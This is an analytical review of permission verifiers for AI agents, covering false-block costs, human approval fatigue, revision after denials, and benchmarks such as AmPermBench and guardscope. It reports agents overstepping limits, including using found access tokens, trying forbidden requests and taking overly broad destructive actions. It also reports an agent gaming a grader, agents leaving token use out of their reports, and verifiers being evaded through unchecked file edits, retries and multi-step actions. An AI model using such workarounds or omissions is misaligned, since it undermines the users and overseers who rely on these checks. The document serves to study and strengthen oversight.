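Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the only wrong approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests, five of them because Safeguard gave no usable verdict. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the weaker Qwen3.5-9B was a much better exchange, since it removed 260 wrong approvals at the cost of 8 lawful ones. However, Qwen3.5-27B alone did better than that pair. A second reviewer is useful only if it catches violations that the first one misses, and it always brings its own false blocks. (Auto mode's second stage does the opposite, since it can only release actions.)

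Whether 171 vetoes are worth one prevented violation depends on the cost of each error. Let a false block cost 1 and a wrong approval cost *r*. On this test set, adding Safeguard pays off only if *r* is greater than 171. In practice violations are rarer than in the test, where they make up more than a third of the requests. If a share π of requests are forbidden and the error rates stay the same, the break-even point is

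*r* = ((1 − π) / π) × (171 / 767) × 448.

With 20 violations in 10,000 requests, *r* is about 50,000. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single wrong approval, but a second reviewer with Safeguard's false-block rate would make sense only where a violation would be catastrophic.

### How people respond to too many prompts

When people must approve each action themselves, they usually respond to frequent interruptions by saying yes. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in March and 97% in August. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions if 20 in 10,000 were violations. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which is better evidence of habit because it suggests they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

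Many users also reduce the number of permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with checks off. In June, close to half of users had a rule that allows shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed the agent to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

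Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners examined a request depended on its risk, time pressure and their trust in the agent. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A tool that offers to remember a user's choice after several approvals is treating them as a lasting preference.

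Letting people write their own rules does not necessarily improve protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. People in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in their group.

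### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode in a larger experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. In each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
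|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so together they would have caught 89.6% if both had reviewed every command. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

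The study is good evidence that people under these conditions miss obvious dangers, but it has limits. Anthropic designed it and reported it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage anything of theirs, and they may have assumed that the vendor had made it safe. Each session contained only one planted command, and after dozens of harmless prompts people have little reason to expect a dangerous one. That may be realistic, but it tests vigilance more than judgement. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's real misses mostly involve a plausible misreading of what the user permitted. Anthropic does not report a false-block rate for the harmless prompts in the same sessions.

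Judging by the numbers in Yan's smaller study, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, and automated review blocked about 54%. That difference could easily be chance, but it is far smaller than the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, more than a third of which were overreach, so they had less time to tire and more reason to stay alert. Human approval seems to work much better when people see few prompts and those prompts often matter.

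Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Simon Willison, a software developer writing on his blog, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in what the agent reads.

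### Whether false blocks make agents less safe

Trębacz and colleagues argue that friction harms security, because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Jing and colleagues expect users to react the same way to repeated false denials.

The behaviour is well documented, but nearly all the evidence concerns prompts that interrupt a person. None of these studies measured whether users turn off an automatic verifier because it makes too many mistakes. Unlike those prompts, an automatic verifier can send a false block back to the agent without involving the user. Anthropic argues that a false block therefore requires "a single retry", after which the agent usually finds an alternative.

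A rough calculation supports this for coding agents. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the agent stopped to ask the user after three of seven denials. If auto mode's false blocks led to questions equally often, the 40 false blocks in the earlier example would cause about 17 needless interruptions per 10,000 judged actions, or roughly one for every violation stopped. Asking a person about every action would cause 10,000 interruptions. The estimate combines figures from two products and relies on only seven denials, but even a considerable error would not close the gap.

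The retry argument is weaker when false blocks cluster. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three denials in a row, and the session ends if nobody is there to ask. Three consecutive false blocks would almost never happen if errors were independent, but they could happen in a few minutes if an agent keeps trying to upload a report to an untrusted storage server.

Higher false-block rates also reduce the number of safe tasks an agent completes. In one set of tests in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, a simulated robot completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a verifier and 45.2% with one that wrongly stopped 26.8% of harmless plans. Adding a camera image to that verifier's input reduced false blocks to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but weakened its defence against attacks.

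A more precise verifier reduces task success much less. *LEANGUARD* (2026) enforced a formal policy on agents in simulated customer service. Task success was 72.7% without the verifier and 70.9% with it when the agents received an explanation for each denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Task success fell to 68.9% when the agents received no explanation for denials.

Recovery also requires another acceptable way to do the task. A coding agent that isn't allowed to delete a branch on the server can often delete the local copy or leave the branch alone. Leah's refund has no safer version, so if the verifier wrongly denies it, the agent can only ask someone to overrule the verdict or leave the customer without the money.

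## Revising an action after a refusal

Leah's refund has no safer version, but many blocked actions do, and a revise verdict is meant to help the agent find one. The agent reads the verifier's reason and proposes another action, which the verifier then judges. This repeats until the verifier allows or refuses a proposal, or the agent reaches a fixed limit on revisions.

Denials in auto mode work similarly. Anthropic also instructs the agent to look for a safer approach in good faith and not to bypass the block.

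### Repairs and workarounds

After a refusal, an agent can revise its action to remove the violation, which is a repair, or to get past the check with the violation intact, which is a workaround. Suppose the verifier stops an agent from deleting old branches on a shared server because the user never mentioned that server. The agent could repair the action by listing the branches and asking the user which to delete. Deleting the same branches by another route, such as a different tool with access to the server, would be a workaround and would still destroy a colleague's work.

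An agent can produce a workaround without intending to deceive the verifier. It may treat the denial like a syntax error and look for a command that works.

If the verifier allows a revised action, its verdict doesn't show whether the action now meets the norm (a repair) or still violates it undetected (a workaround). Suppose agents respond to 100 correct blocks with 70 repairs and 30 workarounds, and the verifier allows every repair and misses 17% of the workarounds. Then about 75 revised actions run, about 5 of them are violations, and the log lists all 75 as recoveries. The true number of violations could be higher, because a workaround differs from the action the verifier caught and may be harder to recognise.

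In two of the systems described below, TRIAD and JevAct, the verifier also has to judge the new proposal without access to the one it just rejected, so it can't compare their effects. The most reliable test is the outcome, in this case whether the branches still exist. A benchmark can check that afterwards, but a verifier has to decide before the action runs.

### TRIAD: sending hijacked plans back

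*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* describes TRIAD, designed for cases where an attacker's instruction has become mixed with a legitimate task. Blocking the whole task stops the attack but also leaves the user's legitimate task unfinished. TRIAD's verifier therefore chooses between "proceed", "update" and "refuse". An update comes with a written analysis of the user's intent, the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, and how they conflict. The agent gets up to three updates at each step. If the verifier still hasn't approved a plan, the run ends without executing it.

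The verifier is Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on feedback written by GPT-5.4. In the training examples, hijacked plans were labelled "update" and requests that were harmful from the start were labelled "refuse".

The main test pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions, placed either in a tool's output or in the user's own request. The table gives simple averages for three agents, running on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. ToolSafe, an earlier system, flags risky tool calls and gives the agent only a generic hint to try something safer, so it is the closest comparison to plain blocking.

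| | Attack in tool output: attack succeeds | User's task completed | Attack in request: attack succeeds | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 82.8% | 31.9% | 82.6% | 8.4% |
| ToolSafe | 5.9% | 12.1% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| TRIAD, verifier before training | 5.1% | 19.1% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
| TRIAD, trained verifier | 6.6% | 72.7% | 11.6% | 61.9% |

For attacks in tool output, TRIAD completes six times as many user tasks as ToolSafe but lets through slightly more attacks. The untrained verifier in the third row could also send plans back, but it mostly refused them. Training made it choose "update" more often, which saved many legitimate tasks but doubled the success rate of attacks placed in the request. The malicious instruction stays in the agent's context during the revision, so the agent can still follow it.

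The gain in completed work applies to tasks under attack. On AgentHarm's legitimate tasks, which contain no planted instructions, TRIAD raised the average refusal rate across four agents from 1.6% to 15.6% and lowered the average completion score from 86.5 to 75.8.

Of 1,885 updates, 93.4% ended in "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision, and 2.5% reached the limit. The 93.4% includes refusals, so it does not measure how often revision repaired an action.

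### OSGuard: two retries on a desktop

*OSGuard* tests revision on 45 computer tasks that pair ordinary instructions with something nearby the agent must not change. In one, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the agent must not delete the browser's other history. After each run, a program inspects files, permissions and settings, so a workaround counts as unsafe even if the verifier allowed it.

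The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the verifier on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. After a block, the verifier gave brief feedback and the agent could revise its action up to twice. If the verifier rejected all three proposals, the run ended.

| Outcome | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Task completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Run ended after rejected retries | – | 2 |

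The verifier turned one unsafe run into a safe one, ended another unsafe run, and also ended a run that had succeeded without it. Three changes in 45 runs could easily be chance. The test also didn't include a version that ended the run at the first block, so it can't show how many tasks the feedback saved.

The effect was probably small because the verifier seldom recognised these dangers, and the agent gets no feedback to act on if the verifier allows its first proposal. The verifier judged 79.9% of actions correctly in OSGuard's separate test of single actions, but no verifier had a macro-F1 (the average F1 score over the three labels) above 0.48 on actions from these 45 tasks.

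### JevAct: a gate that stops checking

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate mainly for customer-service agents with a written policy. Before the agent starts work, a language model converts the policy into yes-or-no questions, rules for combining the answers, and code that checks recorded facts such as dates and amounts. At run time, a decision model called Kev estimates the probability of each answer. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If an action fails the check, the agent receives a list of the problems and proposes an action again.

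For actions that change a record, the agent can revise twice, and the gate does not check the second revision. This prevents a verifier error from blocking a customer indefinitely, but it also lets a violating action run if the agent keeps proposing it. TRIAD and OSGuard end the run instead.

The table gives the average share of tasks that agents solved in all three of three runs.

| Tasks | Agents tested | Without JevAct | With JevAct | Agents that improved |
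|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, 50 tasks | 6 | 56.7% | 59.7% | 4 |
| Telecom support, 114 tasks | 8 | 39.2% | 56.0% | 8 |
| Function calling, 800 tasks | 9 | 38.3% | 41.5% | 9 |

These are gains in completed work over having no gate, and the paper does not compare JevAct with plain blocking. It also does not report a separate violation rate, although a forbidden change to an airline or telecom record would normally make the task count as failed. For the telecom tasks, JevAct also checked whether the agent was giving up before trying every required step. This check may explain the large improvement, but the improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer.

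To test whether JevAct's verdicts mattered, the researchers sent every proposed change on the airline tasks back to the agent once, whether it was right or wrong. With GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded in all three runs on 26% of tasks without a gate, 28% with this indiscriminate re-check, and 40% with JevAct. With gpt-oss-120b, the re-check raised success from 32% to 42%, the same gain as JevAct. Some agents seem to need the specific criticism, while others benefit mostly from being asked to reconsider.

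JevAct's feedback also can't correct errors that its questions don't cover. Of 101 incorrect changes proposed during development, 42 violated none of the questions, because the questions covered the policy but not the customer's request.

### How often agents recover

*LEANGUARD* compares bare denials with explained ones, using five small and medium-sized Qwen models as customer-service agents. A bare denial stated only that the call had not run, while an explained denial named the failed rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

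Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because the agents repeated themselves less. The agents recovered 9.1% of denied actions (48 of 526) with explanations, up from 5.5% (34 of 620) without them. Task success also rose by about two percentage points, but this could be due to chance.

OpenAI's figure is much higher. Trębacz and colleagues report that in internal use, Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. The snapshot described earlier, with four safer alternatives after seven denials, is consistent with this. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed the task in 52 of 68 airline trials and 108 of 131 retail trials that included a denial.

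These rates range from 9% to 82% largely because they measure different things. LEANGUARD counts a recovery only if the agent meets the missing requirement and then carries out the denied action. That definition largely excludes workarounds, but it also excludes cases where the right response was to drop the action. The airline and retail figures include any completed task, even if the agent never needed the denied action. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how they judged whether a solution was acceptable. If the test was whether the reviewer let the agent continue, their figure could include workarounds.

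A verifier with formal rules can sometimes repair a denied call itself. LEANGUARD describes a search that makes small changes to a denied call and proves that the policy permits the result. It found a permitted version for 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the sessions had ended, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

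Agents that receive no explanation may spend much effort searching for a permitted route. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under strict limits on network access, files and privileges. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents saw only ordinary error messages. Some retried, some tried other routes and some gave up. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. Seven of the tasks had no permitted solution.

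### What retries do to the miss rate

Each revision gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If an agent proposed a violating action three times, and each attempt passed independently with that probability, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 43%.

With ten attempts it would be 84%.

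Verdicts on repeated attempts at the same action are unlikely to be independent. As noted earlier, most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier mistook something the user had said for consent. The user's words are still in the transcript at the next attempt, so the classifier will probably interpret them the same way and return the same verdict.

Suppose 10% of violating actions always pass and the other 90% pass 7.8% of the time. The average is still 17%, but the chance that an action passes within three attempts is now

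0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.922³) ≈ 29%.

If the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same action, retrying would leave the figure at 17%. Fixed rules are consistent in this way. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment agents, models facing the strictest policy made 9,385 transfer calls in 4,960 evaluations, and the policy denied them all.

If the agent keeps proposing the same action, 43% is therefore an upper estimate. The chance could be higher if the agent changes the action after each denial, since the changes may make the verifier more likely to allow it. For example, if the chance of passing rose from 17% on the first attempt to 25% on the second and 35% on the third, the chance that at least one attempt passed would be about 60%. The 25% and 35% are invented, and nobody has published the equivalent figures for auto mode.

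Many agents don't keep trying after a refusal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that coding agents behind an enforced gate tried to cross it in only 5 of 90 steps. All five attempts came from the same pairing of agent and model, and the gate blocked them all.

### Limits on repeated denials

Most of these systems limit how long an agent can keep trying, but they differ in what happens at the limit.

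| System | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| TRIAD | Three updates per step | The run ends |
| OSGuard | Two retries per step | The run ends |
| JevAct | Two revisions of a change to a record | The last revision runs unchecked |
| GuardianAgentBench | Set by the developer | The call stays blocked and a person receives an alert |
| Auto mode | Three consecutive denials or 20 in total | The user takes over, or the session ends if there is no user |

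The alert in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) includes the full interaction history and all the verifier's feedback, so the person can see what the agent has tried to do. Codex also stops after repeated denials, and OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

In auto mode, the limit of three consecutive denials keeps the chance that an uninterrupted series of attempts succeeds to the 43% in the first calculation. The limit of 20 covers denials spread over a longer session, but it does little to prevent any single violation, because at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 98% of the time. It is mainly useful for bringing in a person once an agent has been refused many times. It should seldom interrupt an agent that is working properly. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 judged actions on average, though sooner if the errors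 cluster.

Both limits count only the actions that the verifier stops. If a workaround passes on the second attempt, the agent continues with only one denial counted.

### What a reason gives away

Explaining a refusal helps both an honest agent repairing its plan and an agent that is only trying to get past the verifier. Suppose a payment breaks one of eight rules, and the agent changes one feature at a time until the verifier allows it. If the denial gives no reason, the agent needs 4.5 more attempts on average. With a limit of three consecutive denials, it gets only two more attempts and finds the right feature a quarter of the time. If the denial names the rule, the agent can go straight to that feature. These figures don't depend on the agent's motives, so withholding the reason slows honest repairs too.

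The risk of telling an agent why its action was refused depends on what the agent must do to satisfy the rule. A LEANGUARD refusal can safely state that a customer has not confirmed an exchange, because the agent cannot supply the confirmation itself. In LEANGUARD's design, the confirmation comes from a separate trusted screen, applies to that exact action, and works only once. Naming the rule is riskier if the verifier would accept the agent's own claim that the customer had agreed. Auto mode's classifier does not receive the agent's prose, so a stated reason can't help the agent write a better excuse, although it may still help the agent choose a different command.

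This suggests that feedback should state the missing requirement and an acceptable way to meet it, such as "ask the user which branches to delete". An honest agent has little use for the verifier's confidence score or the threshold it missed, but an agent trying only to pass the check could use both. JevAct also limits what an agent can collect by removing each piece of feedback from the conversation after the agent's next proposal, but the agent may then repeat an honest mistake later in the session.

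It is still unclear how much explanations of refusals help agents that are trying to get past the verifier. The experiments with TRIAD, OSGuard, JevAct and LEANGUARD used agents that were trying to complete tasks, sometimes under the influence of an outside attacker, and none compared explained and bare denials for agents trying to evade the verifier. Until someone measures this, there is a case for replacing "revise" with "ask" when an irreversible action lacks authorization and the user is available. The user can say whether to delete the branches on the shared server, and the agent learns nothing about how to get the deletion past the verifier.

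## Passing the check without meeting the norm

An action evades a verifier if it runs and violates the norm, so every miss is an evasion. If the verifier misreads the user's request and lets the agent delete a colleague's branch, the deletion is an evasion even if the agent believed it had permission. The agent's reasons are a separate question, and logs, which usually show what an agent did, show why much less often.

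### How an action gets through

A violating action may never reach the verifier. If it does, the verifier can misread what the user agreed to, accept the agent's flattering description of the action, or judge one harmless-looking step of a harmful series on its own. In each case the agent may or may not be aiming for approval, and different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
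|---|---|
| The action never reached the verifier | An independent record shows the effect, but the verifier's log has no verdict |
| The verifier misread the user's consent | The verdict changes when the user's message states the limits plainly |
| The agent's description made the action look better | The verdict changes when someone removes the description and leaves the action as it was |
| The harm was spread over several steps | The verifier allows each step alone but blocks them when it judges them together |
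| The agent was aiming at the verdict | The agent's reasoning mentions the check, the agent conceals what it did, or it behaves differently when nothing is checking |

Only the last row concerns the agent's purpose, and it can apply together with any of the others. Suppose a verifier judges commands but not file edits, and an agent cancels a job by editing the file that lists the jobs. The log looks the same whether the agent wanted to avoid a verdict or couldn't find the usual command. Repeating the task with a working command would help separate these explanations. Convenience is the better explanation if the agent then uses the command, but if it does so only when no verifier is running, it is probably responding to the verifier.

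### Actions that never reach the verifier

A verifier can check only the actions that pass through the point where it runs. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how much this leaves out. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight arrangements of checks, from none to checks in the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles file and network operations.

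Their analysis found that five of the paths bypass every arrangement except the kernel-level check. For example, a program can keep running after the tool call that started it has finished, or the agent can have the system's scheduler run a task later. A kernel-level check could observe 13 of the 15 paths, but it receives file names and network addresses without the tool call or session behind them. It can detect that a program is deleting a file but has little information about whether the user asked for that.

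The researchers then replayed 15 fixed actions, with no language model involved, while a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. One arrangement combined the harness's permission check with a gateway, a program that inspects traffic between the harness and outside tools. This arrangement checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including file writes, new processes and direct network connections, ran unchecked. Adding the gateway gave the checks more to inspect but did not extend them to any additional path.

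ActPlane, a kernel-level product, did nearly the opposite, checking seven of those eight actions but none of the seven tool calls. Together the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination. In another arrangement, a network filter stopped two direct connections without needing a verdict.

The proportion of unchecked actions, 8 in 15, is not an estimate for a working agent. The researchers chose which actions to test. Those actions cover only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other paths come from analysing the designs. An action counts as "checked" if the verifier received it, whether or not the verifier judged it correctly.

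### AmPermBench: 253 actions under ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the coverage and judgement of Anthropic's auto mode. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts that make the user's aim clear but not its limits. The prompts cover four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files.

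Each kind of work has 32 prompts, which vary in three ways. The instruction has four levels of explicitness, from a direct command to a remark that a stale job "could use attention". The description of the target has four levels of breadth, from one named job to a whole range of tickets. The system is either low-impact or high-impact, such as a queue for development jobs or one for live jobs. A fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorized, based on the ticket number, the owner and the system.

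The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated versions of the usual commands. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected at least one target outside the user's permission.

| | Violations stopped | Violations missed | Legitimate actions allowed | Legitimate actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 |
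| File edits that the classifier never judged | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 violations (81.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project folder without checking them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 violations it checked (70.3%) and stopped 22 of the 69 legitimate actions it checked (31.9%).

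Better coverage alone would therefore have helped only a little. If the classifier had judged every file edit as accurately as it judged other actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81.0% to 70.3%.

Most of the unjudged edits came from one group of tasks, those that involved deleting stored files. When the agent couldn't find the delete command, it often edited the file that recorded them instead, which accounted for 49 of the 78 missed violations in that group. Ji and colleagues say the agent was using the most natural tool available, not deliberately evading the classifier. The job-cancellation tasks give this some support, since agents found the working command more often there and so sent more of their actions to the classifier.

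The share of unjudged actions also depends on the test's design. In the test containers, removing an entry from a project file counts as deleting the stored object. With a real storage service, editing a local list would normally leave the object in place. An unjudged edit is more serious in projects where software automatically applies a configuration file to live systems, because the edit can then shut down a real service.

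The classifier seems to have responded more to how dangerous an action was than to whether it was authorized. It missed 74.7% of violations on high-impact systems, compared with 88.1% on low-impact ones, but it also blocked far more legitimate actions (34.8% on high-impact systems and 9.2% on low-impact ones). A classifier that could tell authorized targets from unauthorized ones would have made fewer errors of both kinds.

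Auto mode made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 with all permission checks off. Safe completion rose most for service restarts, from 43.8% to 59.4%, and fell slightly for file deletion. Each prompt ran only once in each condition, so the four-task difference could be due to chance.

Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled the actions using the fixed rule, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The results are for auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and given the classifier more information, so its miss rate on these prompts may now be different.

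### Why 81% does not contradict 17%

The gap between 81% and Anthropic's own figure of 17% for real overeager actions is too large to be chance, but the two tests used very different cases.

Anthropic's cases were actions that someone had refused or flagged, so they had to be fairly conspicuous. AmPermBench counts every action that breaks its rule, including cancelling one wrong job among several with similar names. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other, and say neither of their miss rates is directly comparable with Anthropic's.

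One classifier could produce both results. Suppose it misses 70% of violations that depend on a fine distinction between targets, and 5% of the more obvious ones. The 5% is invented. If a share *m* of violations are of the difficult kind, the overall miss rate is

0.70*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*).

This equals 17% when *m* is about 18%, and approaches 70% when nearly all the violations are difficult. Predicting a particular company's miss rate from either figure requires some idea of how often its agents face ambiguous requests. Anthropic's figure is probably closer for a team whose agents mostly edit code and run tests. A team that gives agents brief instructions to clean up shared systems should expect more misses.

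AmPermBench is also difficult because auto mode hides the results of tool calls from the classifier. For example, when the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job", the classifier has to decide whether the chosen job is the user's, but it can't see the list that shows who owns each job.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading what the user had consented to, which more information about the system would not correct. In AmPermBench, by contrast, the classifier may interpret the request correctly and still not know which targets it covers. Rerunning the missed cases with the list of owners in the input would show how many have this cause.

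### When the agent's description influences the verdict

An agent's description of an action can lead a verifier to approve a command it would have blocked if given only the command. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its classifier for this reason, but the evidence for the effect in deployed verifiers is weak.

When the company tested the classifier with the prose included, it also added the results of tool calls. The decline in accuracy could therefore have come from the tool results or the longer transcript rather than the prose. A better test would give a verifier the same actions with the agent's original description, with a neutral description and with no description, and count how many verdicts change.

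The question matters more for OpenAI's Auto-review, because its reviewer reads the agent's progress updates. The reviewer could check a claim by looking it up, but OpenAI's published recall figure doesn't measure how often an unchecked claim changes a verdict.

### When each step looks acceptable

Some violations become visible only when a verifier considers the steps together, as when an agent moves an internal file to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. Formally, if a verifier blocks a step only when its estimated harm *h* exceeds a threshold τ, a series of steps can satisfy

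*h*ᵢ ≤ τ for every step *i*, while *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ > τ.

DreamGuard's running summary is meant to catch such a series, and auto mode's classifier can look for one in the agent's earlier actions.

AmPermBench offers indirect evidence. The classifier's miss rate was 94.4% when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it described a broad group without saying whose items they were. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats operations on many targets as risky but seldom flags a precise operation on the wrong target. If so, it would be less likely to flag a series of small deletions than one large deletion with the same effect.

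That conclusion is tentative because the mix of tasks differed between the two groups, and the trend was weaker and uneven within each kind of task. The paper says that the confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap, but the intervals it reports, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, do overlap. The benchmark also didn't test whether agents spread a harmful action over several steps.

More steps also give the verifier more chances to notice something. If an agent spreads a violation over ten steps and the verifier stops each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that it stops at least one is

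1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the probability is only 2% per step, the chance falls to 18%. Spreading the harm across steps therefore gets past a verifier only when each step looks almost entirely ordinary. Even if the verifier stops a later step, the earlier ones have already run and may have done damage.

### What agents do when a barrier holds

The studies discussed so far count what gets past a check. Two others recorded how agents responded to barriers that a language model could not be persuaded to lift.

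*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* gave three coding agents ordinary tasks with a tempting shortcut available. In one set of tasks, a service rejected the agent's request, while the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". In another, the agent's access token didn't work, and a more powerful one was in a file the agent didn't need. In a third, a document or other source contained an instruction to send the agent's token to an unrelated address. A fixed filter blocked the forbidden requests and logged every attempt.

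All five attempts mentioned earlier, out of 90 steps behind the filter, came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 steps. In all 30 filtered runs with the refused service, the agent reported the refusal to the user.

The most persistent agent tried to get past the barrier with seven forbidden requests in one run, two of them with credentials attached. Its final message openly described the attempts to the user and acknowledged that it lacked the second person's confirmation that the action required.

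Disclosure was less reliable when agents used the powerful token they had found. The token reached the service in nine runs, all of them with OpenCode running DeepSeek, and the agent did not mention it in three of the nine final messages. An omission is weaker evidence of concealment than a false statement, because the agent may not have considered the detail worth reporting.

Without the filter, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused three of them. The higher rate doesn't show that the filter discouraged agents from trying, because the unfiltered runs also used a different instruction file. This happened because a mistake in the script left out the intended comparison. Each condition had only 15 runs for each kind of barrier, too few for the planned statistical tests to be conclusive.

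Davidovich and colleagues had a much larger sample, but their barriers restricted legitimate work more than they tempted agents to break a rule. Under the strictest limits, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records included at least one blocked operation. Runs in which agents hit a blocked network address averaged about ten network denials, compared with 1.4 denials in runs where agents lacked the necessary privileges.

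On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the agents gave up early in 2.4% of runs without the limits and 2.7% of runs with them. Most of the additional failures came from running out of time or producing a wrong solution.

To find out what the agents were doing instead, the researchers studied 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks. They attribute 97% of the extra cost to detours, such as building a tool from its source code when the usual download was unavailable. These detours were legitimate, since the operating system still enforced every limit. A monitor that counted every change of approach after a denial as evasion would have raised many false alarms.

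In one task, the agent did clearly evade a different check, the benchmark's grader. The agent had to download a dataset and count its tokens, but the grader checked only whether the answer file contained the right number. In 13 runs the agent passed by submitting that number. The network limit held throughout. In the run that Davidovich and colleagues describe, it had blocked the download, and the agent passed without counting any tokens. The agent may have remembered the number from its training data.

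### Workarounds that developers report

Developers' reports describe similar behaviour in real work. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent's login failed partway through a task. Without asking the user, the agent searched settings files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. Auto mode is designed to block such a search.

Auto mode stopped three other actions during work inside Anthropic. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third needed read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control. Each agent then found a safer method or consulted the user.

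Only the failed upload clearly involves an agent going around an obstacle. The other two are better described as actions much broader than the task required. Anthropic chose all three to illustrate the classifier's successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often similar actions get through.

More serious incidents happened in security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access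 for that test.

Anthropic found two recurring problems in its investigation, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic has also given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

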